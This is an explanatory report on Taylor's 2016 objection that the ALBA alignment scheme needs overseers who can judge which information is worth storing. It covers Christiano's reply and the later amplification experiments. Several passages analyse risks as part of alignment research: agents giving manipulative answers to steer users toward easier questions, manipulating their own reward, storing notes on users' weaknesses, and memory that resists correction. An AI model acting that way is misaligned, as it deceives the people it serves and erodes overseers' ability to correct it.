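# Jessica Taylor's 2016 objection that ALBA needs someone to design good long-term memory

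## What was ALBA, and how did it handle memory?

ALBA, short for "algorithm learning by bootstrapped approval-maximization", is a scheme that Paul Christiano proposed in February 2016 for training a series of ever stronger AI systems that all remain aligned, meaning that they try to do what their users want. Later that year, Jessica Taylor (2016) objected in *ALBA requires incremental design of good long term memory systems* that the people who supervise this training must know which information is worth saving for later. She suspected that much of the difficulty of building aligned AI might lie in that requirement. Christiano replied in a comment that ALBA needs to keep up with a competing AI and stay open to correction, rather than have the best possible memory.

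Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. She was due to start there as a research fellow at the end of summer 2015, according to MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*. She was also the first author of MIRI's machine learning agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016). Christiano was at UC Berkeley, the affiliation he gave as a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). He finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then went to OpenAI, according to a podcast interview with him (Filan, 2021).

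The exchange took place on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI opened to the public in March 2015 for technical discussion of its research problems. *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (MIRI, 2015) lists a post by Christiano. Many early users came from a closed email group on decision theory or from the group blog Less Wrong, according to the forum's post *Welcome, new contributors!*. Taylor and Christiano also spoke at the same colloquium series, whose talks MIRI (2016) put online in September 2016. Taylor wrote for readers who already knew ALBA, and her objection is hard to understand without the details of the scheme.

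### The training loop

Christiano built ALBA on reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its parameters so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. In *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL* he describes what worried him about it. A good reinforcement learner could probably become very effective at acquiring resources and influence, but nobody knew how to build an equally effective agent that would use them as its owners liked. ALBA therefore takes the reward from somebody's judgement of each action. That somebody is the overseer: a person, or a person with AI assistance, who scores or demonstrates behaviour during training. (Taylor's word is "operator".)

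A learner of this kind makes decisions faster than its overseer, but they are only about as good as the overseer can recognize. To get past this limit, ALBA turns each newly trained learner into a better overseer for the next one.

Call the human B⁰. B⁰ scores the actions of a weak learner, A¹, until A¹ acts in ways that B⁰ approves of. The designers then run A¹ many times on a single problem, with an external memory that the runs share, and this whole arrangement is B¹. It is much slower than A¹ and, if all goes well, makes better decisions. B¹ scores a new learner, A². Many runs of A² make up B², which scores A³, and so on:

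Aⁿ = Train(Bⁿ⁻¹)

Bⁿ = Amplify(Aⁿ)

Later writing on these ideas calls the step from Aⁿ to Bⁿ amplification. It makes a slower but more capable system by letting an agent think longer, call itself many times and use external aids. The step from Bⁿ⁻¹ to Aⁿ is called distillation, and it trains a fast agent to do what the slow system approves of or would do. Christiano's slides *Scalable AI control* (2017) present the same loop with the human still involved in the second step. An expert trains a weak agent, then the agent and expert "work together and think longer to find better decisions", and the process repeats.

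In Christiano's example of amplification, a person deliberates for an hour and consults the learner thousands of times, which takes thousands of times the resources the learner uses alone. That is far too slow for everyday decisions, so ALBA uses the amplified system as a teacher and can consult it rarely. If the overseer uses 1,000 times as many resources as the learner and judges one action in 10,000, oversight increases total resource use by a tenth.

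Suppose, as a made-up example, that the users want to know whether a forty-clause lease allows the tenant to sublet. In round one, B⁰ gives A¹ single clauses and asks whether each restricts subletting. A person can check each answer in a minute, so the scores are reliable and A¹ learns the task. In B¹, forty runs of A¹ each read one clause and write a line of notes, and a few more runs combine the notes into a verdict on the whole lease. In round two, A² gets the whole lease at once and B¹ scores its verdicts. Once A² can do in one run what took B¹ about fifty runs of A¹, many runs of A² can form B² and review all of a landlord's leases.

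B¹'s answer depends on these notes. For example, clause 4 might define "the premises" to exclude the garage, which matters only because of clause 31. The run that reads clause 4 has to write the definition down without having seen clause 31. If it doesn't, B¹ gets the lease wrong and teaches A² the wrong answer. So in round one, B⁰ had to train A¹ to take notes as well as read clauses, and had to give high scores to the right sort of note.

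Christiano's case that the loop stays safe rests on two lemmas. The oversight lemma is that if the overseer Bⁿ⁻¹ is aligned and more capable than the learner, training on its scores produces an aligned Aⁿ. The bootstrapping lemma is that if Aⁿ is aligned, many runs of it working together for long enough make up a Bⁿ that is still aligned and capable enough to oversee the next learner. If the series starts with a human who counts as aligned, the two lemmas together imply that every agent in it is aligned. In 2017 Christiano had formalized neither lemma and was unsure that anyone could do so completely. He also pointed out that a small probability of failure may grow exponentially over the rounds.

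Memory matters mostly for the bootstrapping lemma. Bⁿ can outperform Aⁿ only if later runs build on what earlier runs found, so later runs must be able to read a record of those findings.

In *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, written after she left MIRI, Taylor reports that Christiano acknowledged ALBA aligns only systems that work through learning. It does not cover systems that rely on hard-to-learn forms of cognition such as search or logic.

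### Episodes

Training in ALBA comes in episodes. An episode is one self-contained unit: the learner interacts with an environment it does not know and eventually receives a reward. In *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL* Christiano measures a learner against a fixed policy X, a policy being a rule for choosing actions. Learner A is competitive with X if, for every sequence of T episodes,

r₁(A) + … + r_T(A) ≥ r₁(X) + … + r_T(X) − R

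where rₜ is the reward in episode t and R, the regret, is small. The comparison takes the sequence of episodes as given, so a learner gets no credit for making later episodes easier.

Christiano also assumes that the learner maximizes its reward in each episode independently, ignoring how its choices affect later episodes. He calls this assumption "apparently optimistic", though it does not look hard to meet. Most existing algorithms either handle episodes directly or need only trivial changes, and in many contexts a designer can reset the learner between episodes. Independence also has a safety benefit, because a learner with a stake in future episodes has a reason to seek influence over them.

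The learner's task reward in each episode doesn't depend on later episodes, so it gives the learner no reason to save information for them. Suppose a robot takes a photo in episode 40 that would help in episode 90. Its task reward in episode 40 gives it no reason to keep the photo. The same is true of a computation too long to finish in one episode, Taylor's other example of something an overseer would want to carry over. Any reward for saving has to come from the overseer, who must give it before anyone has seen the benefit.

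### Internal state and external memory

Within an episode, a learner can remember things without anyone deciding what it should store. A recurrent agent passes a block of numbers, its internal state, from each step to the next. Training shapes what the agent stores there, based on the rewards at later steps. If something the agent encodes at step 3 helps it earn reward at step 7, training makes it more likely to encode that kind of thing again. People often can't interpret the resulting numbers.

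In the ALBA post, Christiano distinguishes the agent's internal state from external memory, meaning notes and data outside the agent. Writing a note is an action like any other, so training optimizes it to score well with the overseer. A note therefore has to look useful to the overseer when the agent writes it, whereas internal state has to be useful later in the episode.

In a related proposal, *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano describes a procedure an overseer could use to score notes. One learner proposes an action, and 99 times out of 100 the system carries it out. In the remaining case, a second learner may challenge the proposal. If it does, a human scores both the proposal and the challenge, with help from as many AI assistants as she needs, and the system then asks for a new action. Because only scored cases enter the labelled training data, both learners choose as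 if every action would be scored. The proposing learner's possible actions include forgetting part of its history and writing down information it might find useful, and the human evaluates these like any other action. She sees only a small sample of them, from which the learner has to learn to take good notes in general.

In the same proposal, Christiano rules out the shortcut of using gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network's parameters, to find the best internal representation of the situation. He thinks this cannot work "without compromising the format", and postpones the details. He presumably means that a representation tuned for its effect on later scores is no longer something the overseer approved when the agent wrote it.

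ALBA lets a learner use internal state within an episode, but the amplified overseer can carry only external state from one query to the next. Christiano's reason is that preserving internal state across queries would make the amount of training needed grow exponentially. A rough count suggests why. Suppose each answer from an overseer takes 100 runs of the learner inside it, and A³ trains on episodes of 10 steps, with a score for every step. B² then answers 10 queries per episode, which takes 1,000 runs of A². If A² is to keep its internal state throughout, it must itself have trained on episodes of 1,000 steps, because training shapes internal state only through rewards within the same episode. By the same reasoning, A¹ must have trained on episodes of 100,000 steps, with the human B⁰ overseeing all of them. Each further round multiplies the episode length by another 100.

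With external memory, every query starts fresh from the notes, so the episodes do not nest in this way and the learner's training episodes can stay short. But a long piece of thinking can carry information from one query to the next only through notes, and the habit of writing those notes came from some earlier overseer's scores.

### The code

Christiano also implemented ALBA in a repository named *alba*, under the account paulfchristiano. The program uses mock-ups in place of powerful AI and is meant to specify exactly how the system would work. He warns in the repository that it has "deal-breaking problems" and definitely would not be aligned if used with powerful AI.

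The program makes the rule about memory explicit. Every agent has a single method, which takes an observation and returns an action and a new agent. The old agent never changes. If a user asks agent @7 a question, the reply comes from a new agent, @8, which has the exchange in its memory. @7 still has no memory of the question, so the user has to address @8 to continue the conversation.

Christiano chose this design because he thought a program with changeable memory needs shared expectations about who may alter what, and when, which the original agent would need to have from the start. If nothing ever changes, an agent needs only a sense of what makes a reply accurate and helpful. The caller still has to choose which copy to ask and which earlier results to cite in the question.

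One version of the program replaces the learning algorithm with a "memoizer", which memorizes what a slow agent does and queries that agent in any new situation. The memoizer tries to memorize everything, so there is little need to choose what to keep. Memorizing everything is fine for a demonstration with one person typing commands.

### What the weights retain

A learner that starts each episode without notes still has knowledge from earlier ones, because its weights, the parameters that training adjusts, persist between episodes. After several thousand leases, A² has a good grasp of what "assign" and "sublet" mean, without anyone having to tell it to retain that. Such knowledge builds up because the same skills repeatedly raise the score.

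Training won't reliably store information in the weights that rarely raises the score, such as the definition in clause 4 of one particular lease, or a lemma that the system proves today and will need once, two hundred episodes from now. To use such information later, the system must deliberately write it down, and the overseer must have rewarded it for doing so.

Christiano did not list memory as a separate problem among the open problems he gave in January 2017. He listed the expert's task of training a weaker agent, robust learning, semi-supervised learning (learning when only some of the data have scores), and the requirement that human, agent and time together "must outperform the agent, while remaining aligned". Note-taking belongs under the last problem, because extra time helps a system little if it loses its intermediate results.

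## Why did Taylor think someone must know what is worth storing?

An ALBA agent saves something for a later episode only if its overseer rewards it for saving. In *ALBA requires incremental design of good long term memory systems* Taylor asks what the overseer must know to give that reward well. Her argument comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Users will want some information to survive from one episode to the next.
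2. Saving a piece of information is an action.
3. ALBA trains agents on an overseer's scores for their actions, so the overseer must score acts of saving.
4. A good score for an act of saving depends on how useful the information will be in later episodes.
5. The agent can't save everything, so the overseer can't just approve every act of saving.

Therefore the overseer must have some idea of which information is worth storing.

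The overseer has to forecast how useful the photo from episode 40 will be and base the score for keeping it on that forecast. Waiting until episode 90 to see whether anyone had used the photo would avoid premise 4, but it would also give the agent a stake in later episodes, which Christiano's setup rules out.

### Photographs and lemmas

Taylor grants that premise 5 is usually false for physical observations. Ten thousand photographs of five megabytes each take up 50 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary disk, so a robot can keep them all. The search for the right photograph can wait until a task calls for it, when the system knows what to look for.

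She thinks premise 5 is true of what she calls "logical" information, meaning the results of computations. To store every result, a system would have to run every computation, which would be a problem even with ample disk space. A proof, for example, may take up only a few kilobytes but require a lot of computation to find.

Suppose a system has a list of 1,000 lemmas that might help with future problems. Each takes an hour to prove, and the system has ten hours to spare, so someone has to choose which ten to prove. If the overseer picks at random, a lemma that turns out to matter has a 1% chance of being chosen. If the overseer can first narrow the list to 50 plausible candidates that include that lemma, the chance rises to 20%. So even rough knowledge of what will matter helps a lot.

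A bad choice does less damage here than it would with photographs. A photo that nobody kept is gone, but the system can still prove a missing lemma later if it has an hour to spare, so for short computations a poor choice only wastes time. Taylor writes about which results to "cache", a programmer's word for keeping a result at hand to avoid computing it again.

Mistakes about what to store do more harm when a computation takes longer than an episode. If episodes last an hour, a 40-hour computation can finish only if the agent saves its partial results 39 times. An overseer who sees no point in those partial results will give low scores for saving them, so the system will never get the answer.

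### Whose notes are useful to whom

Taylor hopes that overseers can make these choices "without essentially already understanding how to program an aligned AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. If overseers needed that understanding first, ALBA would depend on a solution to the problem it is meant to solve. Taylor thinks people may be able to guess quite well what is useful to store without knowing much about the learning system that will use it.

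In Taylor's worst case, the overseer can't tell what is worth storing, because that depends heavily on the system's cognitive architecture, meaning how it represents and reasons with knowledge. She compares this with two people studying for the same test, who will probably read different material and do different mental work. If one could see the other's mental work, it probably wouldn't help much, because the memories would be in a "different mental language". Similarly, an overseer choosing for an unfamiliar AI might reward neat general lemmas when that AI would gain more from a table of intermediate values that looks like noise to a person.

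Taylor offers two considerations against this worst case. First, people do share memories over long periods, for example in books. Books work, though much less efficiently than personal notes, because more than one person has to understand them. An overseer could likewise reward an agent for writing notes that many kinds of reader can use, and accept some loss of efficiency.

The other is a way to hedge. If the designers are unsure which of n architectures the system will end up using, they can store whatever would be useful to any of them. This multiplies the long-term thinking and memory required by at most n. If four candidate architectures each need ten lemmas that take an hour apiece, the total is at most 40 hours. If six of the ten lemmas are the same for all four, it falls to 6 + 4 × 4 = 22 hours. Taylor hopes for this sort of reduction because uncertainty about architectures probably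 has some structure.

The hedge is weaker than the bound suggests because it works only if the right architecture is on the list and someone knows what each listed architecture would need stored. If the overseers can't tell what one unfamiliar architecture needs, a list of four doesn't help them. The bound limits the loss from being unsure which architecture will win out, but it doesn't give the overseers the knowledge they lack in the worst case.

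### The comparison with priors

Taylor also considers the general problem, where someone must guess which computations the system will need later before getting much feedback. She thinks this is "at least as hard" as having a good prior. A prior assigns probabilities before the evidence comes in. A physical prior covers the ways the world might be, and a logical prior covers mathematical claims not yet proved or refuted.

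She offers this as an intuition, without proof, but the lemma example makes it easy to understand. To rank the 1,000 lemmas, an overseer has to predict which problems will come up, which is a question about the world. It also has to judge which lemmas are true and which would shorten later proofs, before doing the mathematics that would settle those questions. What is worth storing depends heavily on the future tasks. *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (2026) points out that an agent that talks with people may need to remember facts about them, while one that plays strategic games should keep general skills rather than details that change from game to game.

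ALBA is an indirect method that gets good judgement by asking people who have AI assistance, without anyone writing that judgement down in advance. Taylor argues that someone who prefers such a method is probably already pessimistic about specifying good priors in any other way. That person also shouldn't expect to solve the general memory problem before AGI exists, although theorists could still understand parts of it earlier.

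None of this implies that ALBA fails, because it may never need anyone to make good choices far in advance for a very capable system, as the general problem requires.

### Choosing one round at a time

Taylor is optimistic mainly because she thinks overseers can solve the problem incrementally. They first decide what fairly weak learners should store. Later, the learner they have just trained helps them decide what a stronger one should store, so nobody has to know at the outset what a very capable system will need.

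In the lemma example, a mathematician might begin by rewarding a weak learner for saving lemmas of the kind found in textbooks. The next overseer has time, as the mathematician did not, to attempt a sample of typical problems with and without a given lemma and measure how much time the lemma saves. It can then base its scores on measurement as well as taste. This works as long as the sample resembles the problems that come later. Even this overseer has to guess the value of a lemma that will first be used several rounds later, in a kind of problem that nobody has yet posed.

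Taylor says that anyone who is optimistic about bootstrapping in general should be optimistic about this part too. That is reasonable, because a stronger overseer should be better than a weaker one at judging what to store. But it justifies only as much confidence as the reader already had in bootstrapping. Taylor's own confidence was limited. She later wrote in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* that ALBA rests on plausibility arguments, including the argument that amplification plausibly works. She found such arguments hard to act on, because people who believe something is plausible seldom have a strong model of why it would be true. She doesn't return to memory in that post.

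In the 2016 post, right after giving her reason for optimism, Taylor calls the choice of what to store one of the "most magic" parts of ALBA. She writes that if most of the alignment problem is hidden somewhere in ALBA, this choice is "a pretty good guess" at where. She doesn't claim that the problem is hidden anywhere in ALBA, or that the incremental solution fails. She suspects that the description of ALBA sounds complete partly because it leaves a hard judgement to the overseer without explaining how the overseer makes it.

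### Learning to learn

An obvious response is to let training discover what is worth storing. Taylor discusses this idea as "learning to learn" and cites a paper in which researchers trained a deep learning system to update a neural network's parameters. She doesn't give the title in her text, but the description fits *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2016), in which one network is trained to make changes to a second network's parameters that improve the second's performance.

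This is a kind of memory because the second network's parameters retain information from the examples it has seen. The first network learns what to retain by learning to make good updates, and no person has to judge individual updates. Taylor accepts this approach as a special case of working out which information to store between episodes.

She doesn't think such training changes the nature of the problem, because it can keep good statistical guarantees only over a limited horizon. To find out whether a habit of saving information helps over 1,000 episodes, a designer needs many separate stretches of 1,000 episodes. A million episodes contain 1,000 such stretches but only ten stretches of 100,000, so the learner has too few examples of habits that help over very long periods.

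Taylor argues that if the horizon is T episodes, the designers might as well treat each block of T episodes as one long episode. Suppose a block has 100 episodes, and the robot takes its photo in episode 40 and needs it in episode 90. The two episodes share a reward, so training encourages the robot to keep the photo. But if the robot takes the photo in episode 95 and needs it in episode 105, the two episodes are in different blocks, and the overseer again has to judge in advance whether the photo is worth keeping.

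Grouping episodes into blocks means the problem arises at fewer boundaries. A million separate episodes have 999,999 boundaries between them, while 1,000 blocks of 1,000 episodes have 999. Taylor thinks this makes the problem somewhat easier, and that success at learning to learn gives some reason to expect good performance within the longer episodes. However, blocks also give the overseer more work.

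### What blocks cost the overseer

Taylor bases her estimate on results about partial monitoring, the part of learning theory about learners who get only limited feedback on their choices. She sets the amount of oversight so that the loss it causes roughly equals the other losses. The following calculation is a reconstruction from that description.

Let there be N episodes, of which the overseer scores m. With m scores, the learner can estimate how good a policy is to within about 1/√m. Taylor relies on the same relationship in *Predicting HCH using expert advice* (Taylor, 2016), a post about predicting an idealized group of people who consult copies of one another. There the amount of data needed to predict a person's answers to within ε grows as 1/ε². (In a note to that post she calls the basic picture "pretty sketchy", partly because it assumes predictors with unlimited computing power.)

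An error of 1/√m per episode adds up to a loss, or regret, of about N/√m over all N episodes. The overseer's own work costs m. The two are equal when

m = N/√m, so m^(3/2) = N and m = N^(2/3).

This amount of oversight balances regret against the burden of oversight, because regret falls as oversight increases. The N^(2/3) rate is also the known rate for the harder class of learnable partial monitoring problems, which supports this reading of her argument.

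Now group the episodes into blocks of T. There are N/T blocks, and by the same rule the overseer must score (N/T)^(2/3) of them. Taylor assumes that the time it takes to oversee an episode is roughly proportional to its length, so each block takes T times as long as a single episode. The total is

T · (N/T)^(2/3) = N^(2/3) · T^(1/3),

which is T^(1/3) times the original amount.

| | Single episodes | Blocks of 1,000 |
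|---|---|---|
| Units to learn from | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Units the overseer scores | 10,000 | 100 |
| Oversight, in lengths of one episode | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of all activity the overseer examines | 1% | 10% |

With a million episodes and blocks of 1,000, oversight therefore grows tenfold. The overseer scores far fewer units, but each is so much longer that the total work rises. At the extreme, where T equals N, there is only one episode, so there are no boundaries to carry information across, but the overseer has to examine the whole episode.

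Taylor expects it to be slightly harder to oversee "few small episodes, versus lots of large episodes", but she seems to have swapped "small" and "large". Her calculation supports the view that a few large episodes are harder to oversee than many small ones.

"Slightly" is fair as long as T is modest, because a cube root grows slowly, so blocks of eight episodes only double the work. The estimate also assumes that oversight time is proportional to length. An overseer judging a block has to follow how early choices affect later ones, including what the agent saved and whether it was useful. If that takes longer than judging the same episodes one at a time, the work grows faster than T^(1/3).

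Blocks also bring back an incentive that short episodes remove. Say each episode is one question, and the answer can affect which question comes next. A landlord's assistant may get a hard follow-up question about case law if it calls a clause risky, but an easy question about parking if it calls the clause harmless. The assistant gains nothing from steering the conversation if its reward covers only one question, but if its reward covers a block of 1,000, it can score better by giving manipulative answers that lead to easier questions.

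Taylor warns designers not to create this incentive by accident and gives two ways to avoid it. They can fix the questions ahead of time, which rules out follow-up questions that depend on the answers. Or they can use a training procedure that compares the assistant with alternative policies answering the same list of questions, as Christiano's measure of regret does.

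## Did Christiano's reply answer the objection?

In a comment of a few sentences under Taylor's post, Christiano points out that ALBA only has to compete with the benchmark AI and remain corrigible, not match any "best possible" memory system. The benchmark AI is the system a rival could build without regard to alignment. A corrigible agent helps its overseers stay informed and able to correct it.

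To compete, Christiano would "co-opt whatever mechanism the benchmark AI uses" for deciding what to store. He concedes that this "involves some subtleties", because the designers need a benign analog of the mechanism, one that does the same job without optimizing for anything its users would object to. But nobody would have to know which computations people will later want to run or which cognitive architecture they will adopt. He also thinks corrigibility requires little from memory, and that an agent could probably stay corrigible without any.

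### Matching a rival

In his slides, Christiano (2017) gives a reason for aiming at this standard. If people can have aligned versions of whatever AI systems actually work, everyone is happy. Otherwise, developers have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment, unaligned AI gains influence, and society faces a legal and political problem. How hard that problem is depends on how close the aligned versions came to matching the unaligned ones.

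Christiano made the standard more exact in a forum discussion. For each research programme that might yield powerful AI, he wants a general recipe that turns the programme's intermediate products, such as its hardware, models and optimization algorithms, into a benign AI. That AI should compete with whatever the programme would produce. The extra effort, C(E), should be sublinear in the effort spent on the programme, E, meaning that C(E)/E shrinks towards zero as E grows. With C(E) = √E, for example, a programme that took 10,000 units of effort would need another 100, or 1%, and one that took a million would need another 1,000, or 0.1%. Christiano expects that such recipes exist for some programmes and not for others. He thinks that if he could demonstrate that a programme has none, he could persuade people to treat it with care.

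A relative standard is much easier for the overseer to meet. In the lemma example, if the benchmark AI picks the lemma that turns out to matter 20% of the time, ALBA's agent has to manage about 20%. If the benchmark picks at random, 1% is enough. The people who build the benchmark don't know the future tasks either, so they must have found some mechanism that works without that knowledge, and ALBA's designers can start from that mechanism. They would also use the benchmark's architecture, so they wouldn't have to store information for several architectures.

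Christiano's reply resolves Taylor's general problem of guessing far in advance what to compute. It also resolves her worst case, as long as the storage mechanism comes with the architecture it suits. But it does not refute her premises about training. If saving is an action the agent chooses, ALBA still needs an overseer to score it.

The designers can't just copy the mechanism, because it may serve the wrong goal. Suppose a rival's letting assistant has learned to keep whatever information later raises rental income. It might keep a note that a tenant is too anxious to dispute a charge. The benign analog should be just as good at spotting useful information, but it should look for information that serves purposes the users approve of. In ALBA, the overseer supplies that criterion. Christiano's plan therefore works best when the designers can separate a mechanism's ability to predict what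 will be useful from the goal it served.

Benignity alone is a weak requirement. Christiano gave a window as an example of something benign, though a window doesn't protect anyone from a harmful sight on the other side. A memory full of useless notes is also benign. Only the competition with the benchmark requires the notes to be useful.

In the same discussion, another commenter objected that developers might have a recipe for technique A and another for technique B, but none for the more efficient system that combines them. Christiano hoped to handle A, then B, then the combination, and expected some combinations to bring new problems. He thought the programme had little chance of success "without new abstractions". A learner with a long-term memory is such a combination. Even if the learner and the memory are each benign alone, a later agent may use a stored note in a way that nobody considered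 when scoring the note.

### What the overseer still has to judge

Christiano doesn't say what storage mechanism he expects the benchmark to have, and neither he nor Taylor works through the possibilities. The following analysis of how his plan would fare is therefore this report's own.

A benchmark might store information by a fixed rule, such as keeping every camera image from the past year or every lemma that took more than an hour to prove. ALBA's designers can copy such a rule directly. An ordinary program carries it out, so the agent no longer chooses what to save and the overseer has nothing to score. But a rule about which proofs to keep doesn't determine which proofs to attempt, and for logical information, attempting proofs takes more computation than storing them. To remove the difficulty, the rule has to cover both choices, for example by having the system work through a textbook's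 theorems in order.

Many benchmark systems would probably learn what to store by training on long blocks of episodes with a shared reward. ALBA would train the same kind of network on the same blocks, using the overseer's scores as the reward. The overseer then wouldn't need to predict what will be useful later in a block, but it would have to judge whole blocks rather than single episodes.

Taylor's estimate that blocks of T episodes multiply the oversight by T^(1/3) shows whether this meets Christiano's standard. Out of N episodes in total, the overseer has to examine a share of roughly

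(T/N)^(1/3).

With T fixed at 1,000, that share falls from 10% for a million episodes to 1% for a billion, so the overhead is sublinear if N measures the effort. But if more heavily trained benchmarks also retain information for longer, so that T is always a thousandth of N, the share stays at 10% however large the project becomes, and the recipe does not meet Christiano's standard.

The stored information may also be unreadable. If the letting assistant's memory is long rows of numbers, an overseer can see that the assistant handled a thousand queries well and still not know whether the numbers encode lease terms or tenants' weaknesses. Researchers call the general problem of giving an overseer enough information about what an agent is doing to evaluate it informed oversight. Taylor argues in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* that a formal analysis of informed oversight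 would need a model of humans as reasoners with limited computing power, and nobody has a suitable one. Christiano answered that it should be possible to analyse such schemes using only abstractions like "optimization power". For amplification, he hoped for an argument based on plausible empirical assumptions supported by very good evidence.

Christiano's plan is weakest if the benchmark uses search or explicit reasoning to decide what to store. Such a system might generate a thousand problems that could come up next month, test which lemmas would shorten the solutions, and prove those lemmas. Its storage mechanism is then a large part of its intelligence. The designers can reuse this reasoning only if they understand it well enough to give it a different goal. Otherwise they have to train a substitute, and an overseer must score judgements about which lemmas will matter. This is Taylor's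 original requirement, except that the substitute only has to be as good as the benchmark.

### Learning, search and logic

Taylor had recommended reading a post called *Not just learning* before hers. As its title suggests, that post relates to AI systems with components besides learning. In her 2017 assessment of Christiano's agenda, she explained why she thought ALBA could match only rivals that rely on learning.

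On her account, ALBA copies the part of a rival's strategy that feedback can explain. This includes object recognition, because there is feedback on whether the system recognized the object. It excludes philosophy, because people who give feedback on philosophical arguments need a way of doing philosophy that the feedback doesn't supply. By that test, choosing lemmas for problems that nobody has yet posed looks closer to philosophy.

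Taylor also lists ways people could have reason to expect an AI to be powerful without being able to explain its power as learning. Its designers might organize it very much like a human brain, or produce it by natural selection in one large world that they can't efficiently split into smaller ones. They might also understand reasoning well enough to program it. ALBA's designers could not analyse any of these systems well enough to build an equivalent.

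Christiano mostly agreed with her description of his position. He accepted that AI has many drivers other than learning, but argued that learning was then the dominant component of powerful AI, which made it both more urgent and easier to study. He thought learning posed much harder safety problems than the alternatives. It also seemed to him the "hard part" of analysing those alternatives, including evolution and brain-inspired designs, because it was where he got stuck when he tried. He called an AI made from learning alone the single most likely possibility, though "not particularly likely". An essay in his roundup *My recent posts* similarly argues that research should first consider AI that involves no "unknown unknowns".

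These are good reasons to work on learning first. They are less reassuring about memory, because a benchmark could learn most of its skills and still select what to store by some method other than learning.

Christiano thought that ALBA could incorporate search in a "straightforward way". He thought the main obstacle was achieving security amplification, which means making a system harder to push into bad behaviour with unusual inputs. ALBA needs this anyway, but search makes the need easy to see, because a program that searches a million possible notes for the highest-scoring one may well find a note that the scoring method badly overrates. At the time of the roundup, Christiano's leading candidate for security amplification was meta-execution, a way of dividing a task into many small steps. He said it was "totally unclear" how well it could work. One commenter on Taylor's assessment couldn't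 see the straightforward extension, guessed that she hadn't seen it either, and asked for a post explaining it.

Christiano found it harder to say what a useful technique for logic would look like, other than "run your agent for a while". He wrote that ALBA can do that too, though it requires "something like these ideas", and he gave a link. He may have meant the ideas in *Learning and logic*, his essay on Arbital, a site for explanatory articles. In it he asks how a system could learn to judge logical statements that are too hard for anyone to check.

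His tentative scheme is a game between two programs. P assigns probabilities to statements, and A earns a reward for finding inconsistencies in them. For any statements φ and ψ, the probability of φ should equal the probability of "φ and ψ" plus that of "φ and not ψ". If P gives φ a probability of 0.7 but gives the two combinations 0.5 and 0.1, A can challenge it and collect the reward. P then receives a penalty that depends on how far its probabilities are from the nearest consistent set. The game is meant to make P's estimates more reliable, even for statements that nobody can evaluate directly.

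P will always have some inconsistencies left, so training can make it consistent only on the kinds of question that A tends to select. If the users care about a particular statement, A has to select challenges that bear on it. Christiano considers rewarding A for challenges that P's own estimates link to that statement, and training a separate function to measure relevance. He has no principled reason to think either would work. He calls relevance the scheme's most important deficiency, and says that without a solution "the whole thing is useless".

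Choosing which inconsistencies to pursue is much like choosing which lemmas to prove. Taylor's problem is harder in one respect, because Christiano assumes for simplicity that the users already know which statement they care about, while an ALBA overseer has to choose lemmas before anyone knows what they are for. A is also like an ALBA agent in that its reward covers only the next round, so it gains nothing from work whose benefits come later. Running the agent for longer doesn't avoid the difficulty, since a long computation needs a way to keep its intermediate results.

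### Staying correctable without memory

Christiano's claim about corrigibility is easier to defend. Suppose a user tells a household robot on Monday to stay out of the nursery. A robot that remembers nothing overnight accepts the correction and leaves at once, but goes in again on Tuesday. The overseers can fix this by giving the robot a list of standing instructions each morning, or by training the rule into its weights. Somebody still has to remember the correction, but the overseers know what they have forbidden and don't need to predict anybody's future computations.

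The owner also needs to find out what the robot has done. If it broke a vase in episode 40 and the owner asks about it in episode 90, a robot without memory can't answer. A complete log of its observations and actions would settle most such questions. Taylor points out that a system can't store the result of every computation it might run, but a log only has to cover what the robot saw and did.

Less memory may even make an agent easier to control. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post about agents built on language models, argues that models that keep learning after release may change their goals. Safety training would also no longer come last, so later learning could undo it. Goals and values could spread between copies of a model through a shared memory bank. An agent that starts each episode with the same weights and no notes can't change in these ways.

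But if the benchmark performs well because it has a long memory, ALBA's agents need one too. The agent that has to stay corrigible then has the borrowed memory. If that memory consists of readable notes, the overseers can inspect it and delete an entry that makes the agent resist correction. If it consists of numbers that the agent learned to use over a thousand episodes, the overseers may not know which ones to delete, and deleting them all could leave the agent unable to compete.

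## Did the problem carry over to iterated amplification?

In March 2017 Christiano described ALBA as one implementation of a more general strategy, which has been called iterated amplification since 2018. It kept ALBA's loop of amplification and distillation. The later discussions described below resemble Taylor's objection in places, but none of them cites her post.

In his 2017 description, Christiano wrote that a trained agent can do a task only if its overseer can do it and the learning algorithm can learn it. This implies, though he didn't say so, that a better learning algorithm won't help if the overseer can't tell which results are worth saving.

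Christiano also suggested merging the whole series into one agent, which would help to score its own training while it learned. That would avoid training many agents, but Taylor's optimism rested on separate rounds, in which a finished learner helps decide what the next should store. Christiano warned that a merged agent might manipulate its reward in ways that lead to more manipulation. For instance, it might write notes that lead it to approve of more notes like them. He proposed having the human sometimes decide without the agent, or using an older version of the agent as the judge. He acknowledged that both partly bring back the separate rounds.

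### What the 2018 experiments trained

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, implemented the loop for question answering. An expert, H, receives a question and asks the current agent, X, a subquestion. H reads X's answer, asks another subquestion, and gives a final answer after a fixed number of subquestions. X then learns to predict that final answer directly from the question. To save the expert's time, a second model learns to imitate H and produces most of the training data.

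They tried this on five artificial puzzles, with a hand-written algorithm in place of a human expert. In one, X sees a shuffling rule for 64 numbers and must work out where a given number ends up after up to 64 shuffles. In another, X must find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links. In the other three, X must trace variables through a list of assignments, sum a function over all inputs that match a pattern, and find the root of a tree.

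X learned all five almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. The main advantage of amplification was that the expert had to supply only tens of thousands of examples of how to break a question down, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of solved examples.

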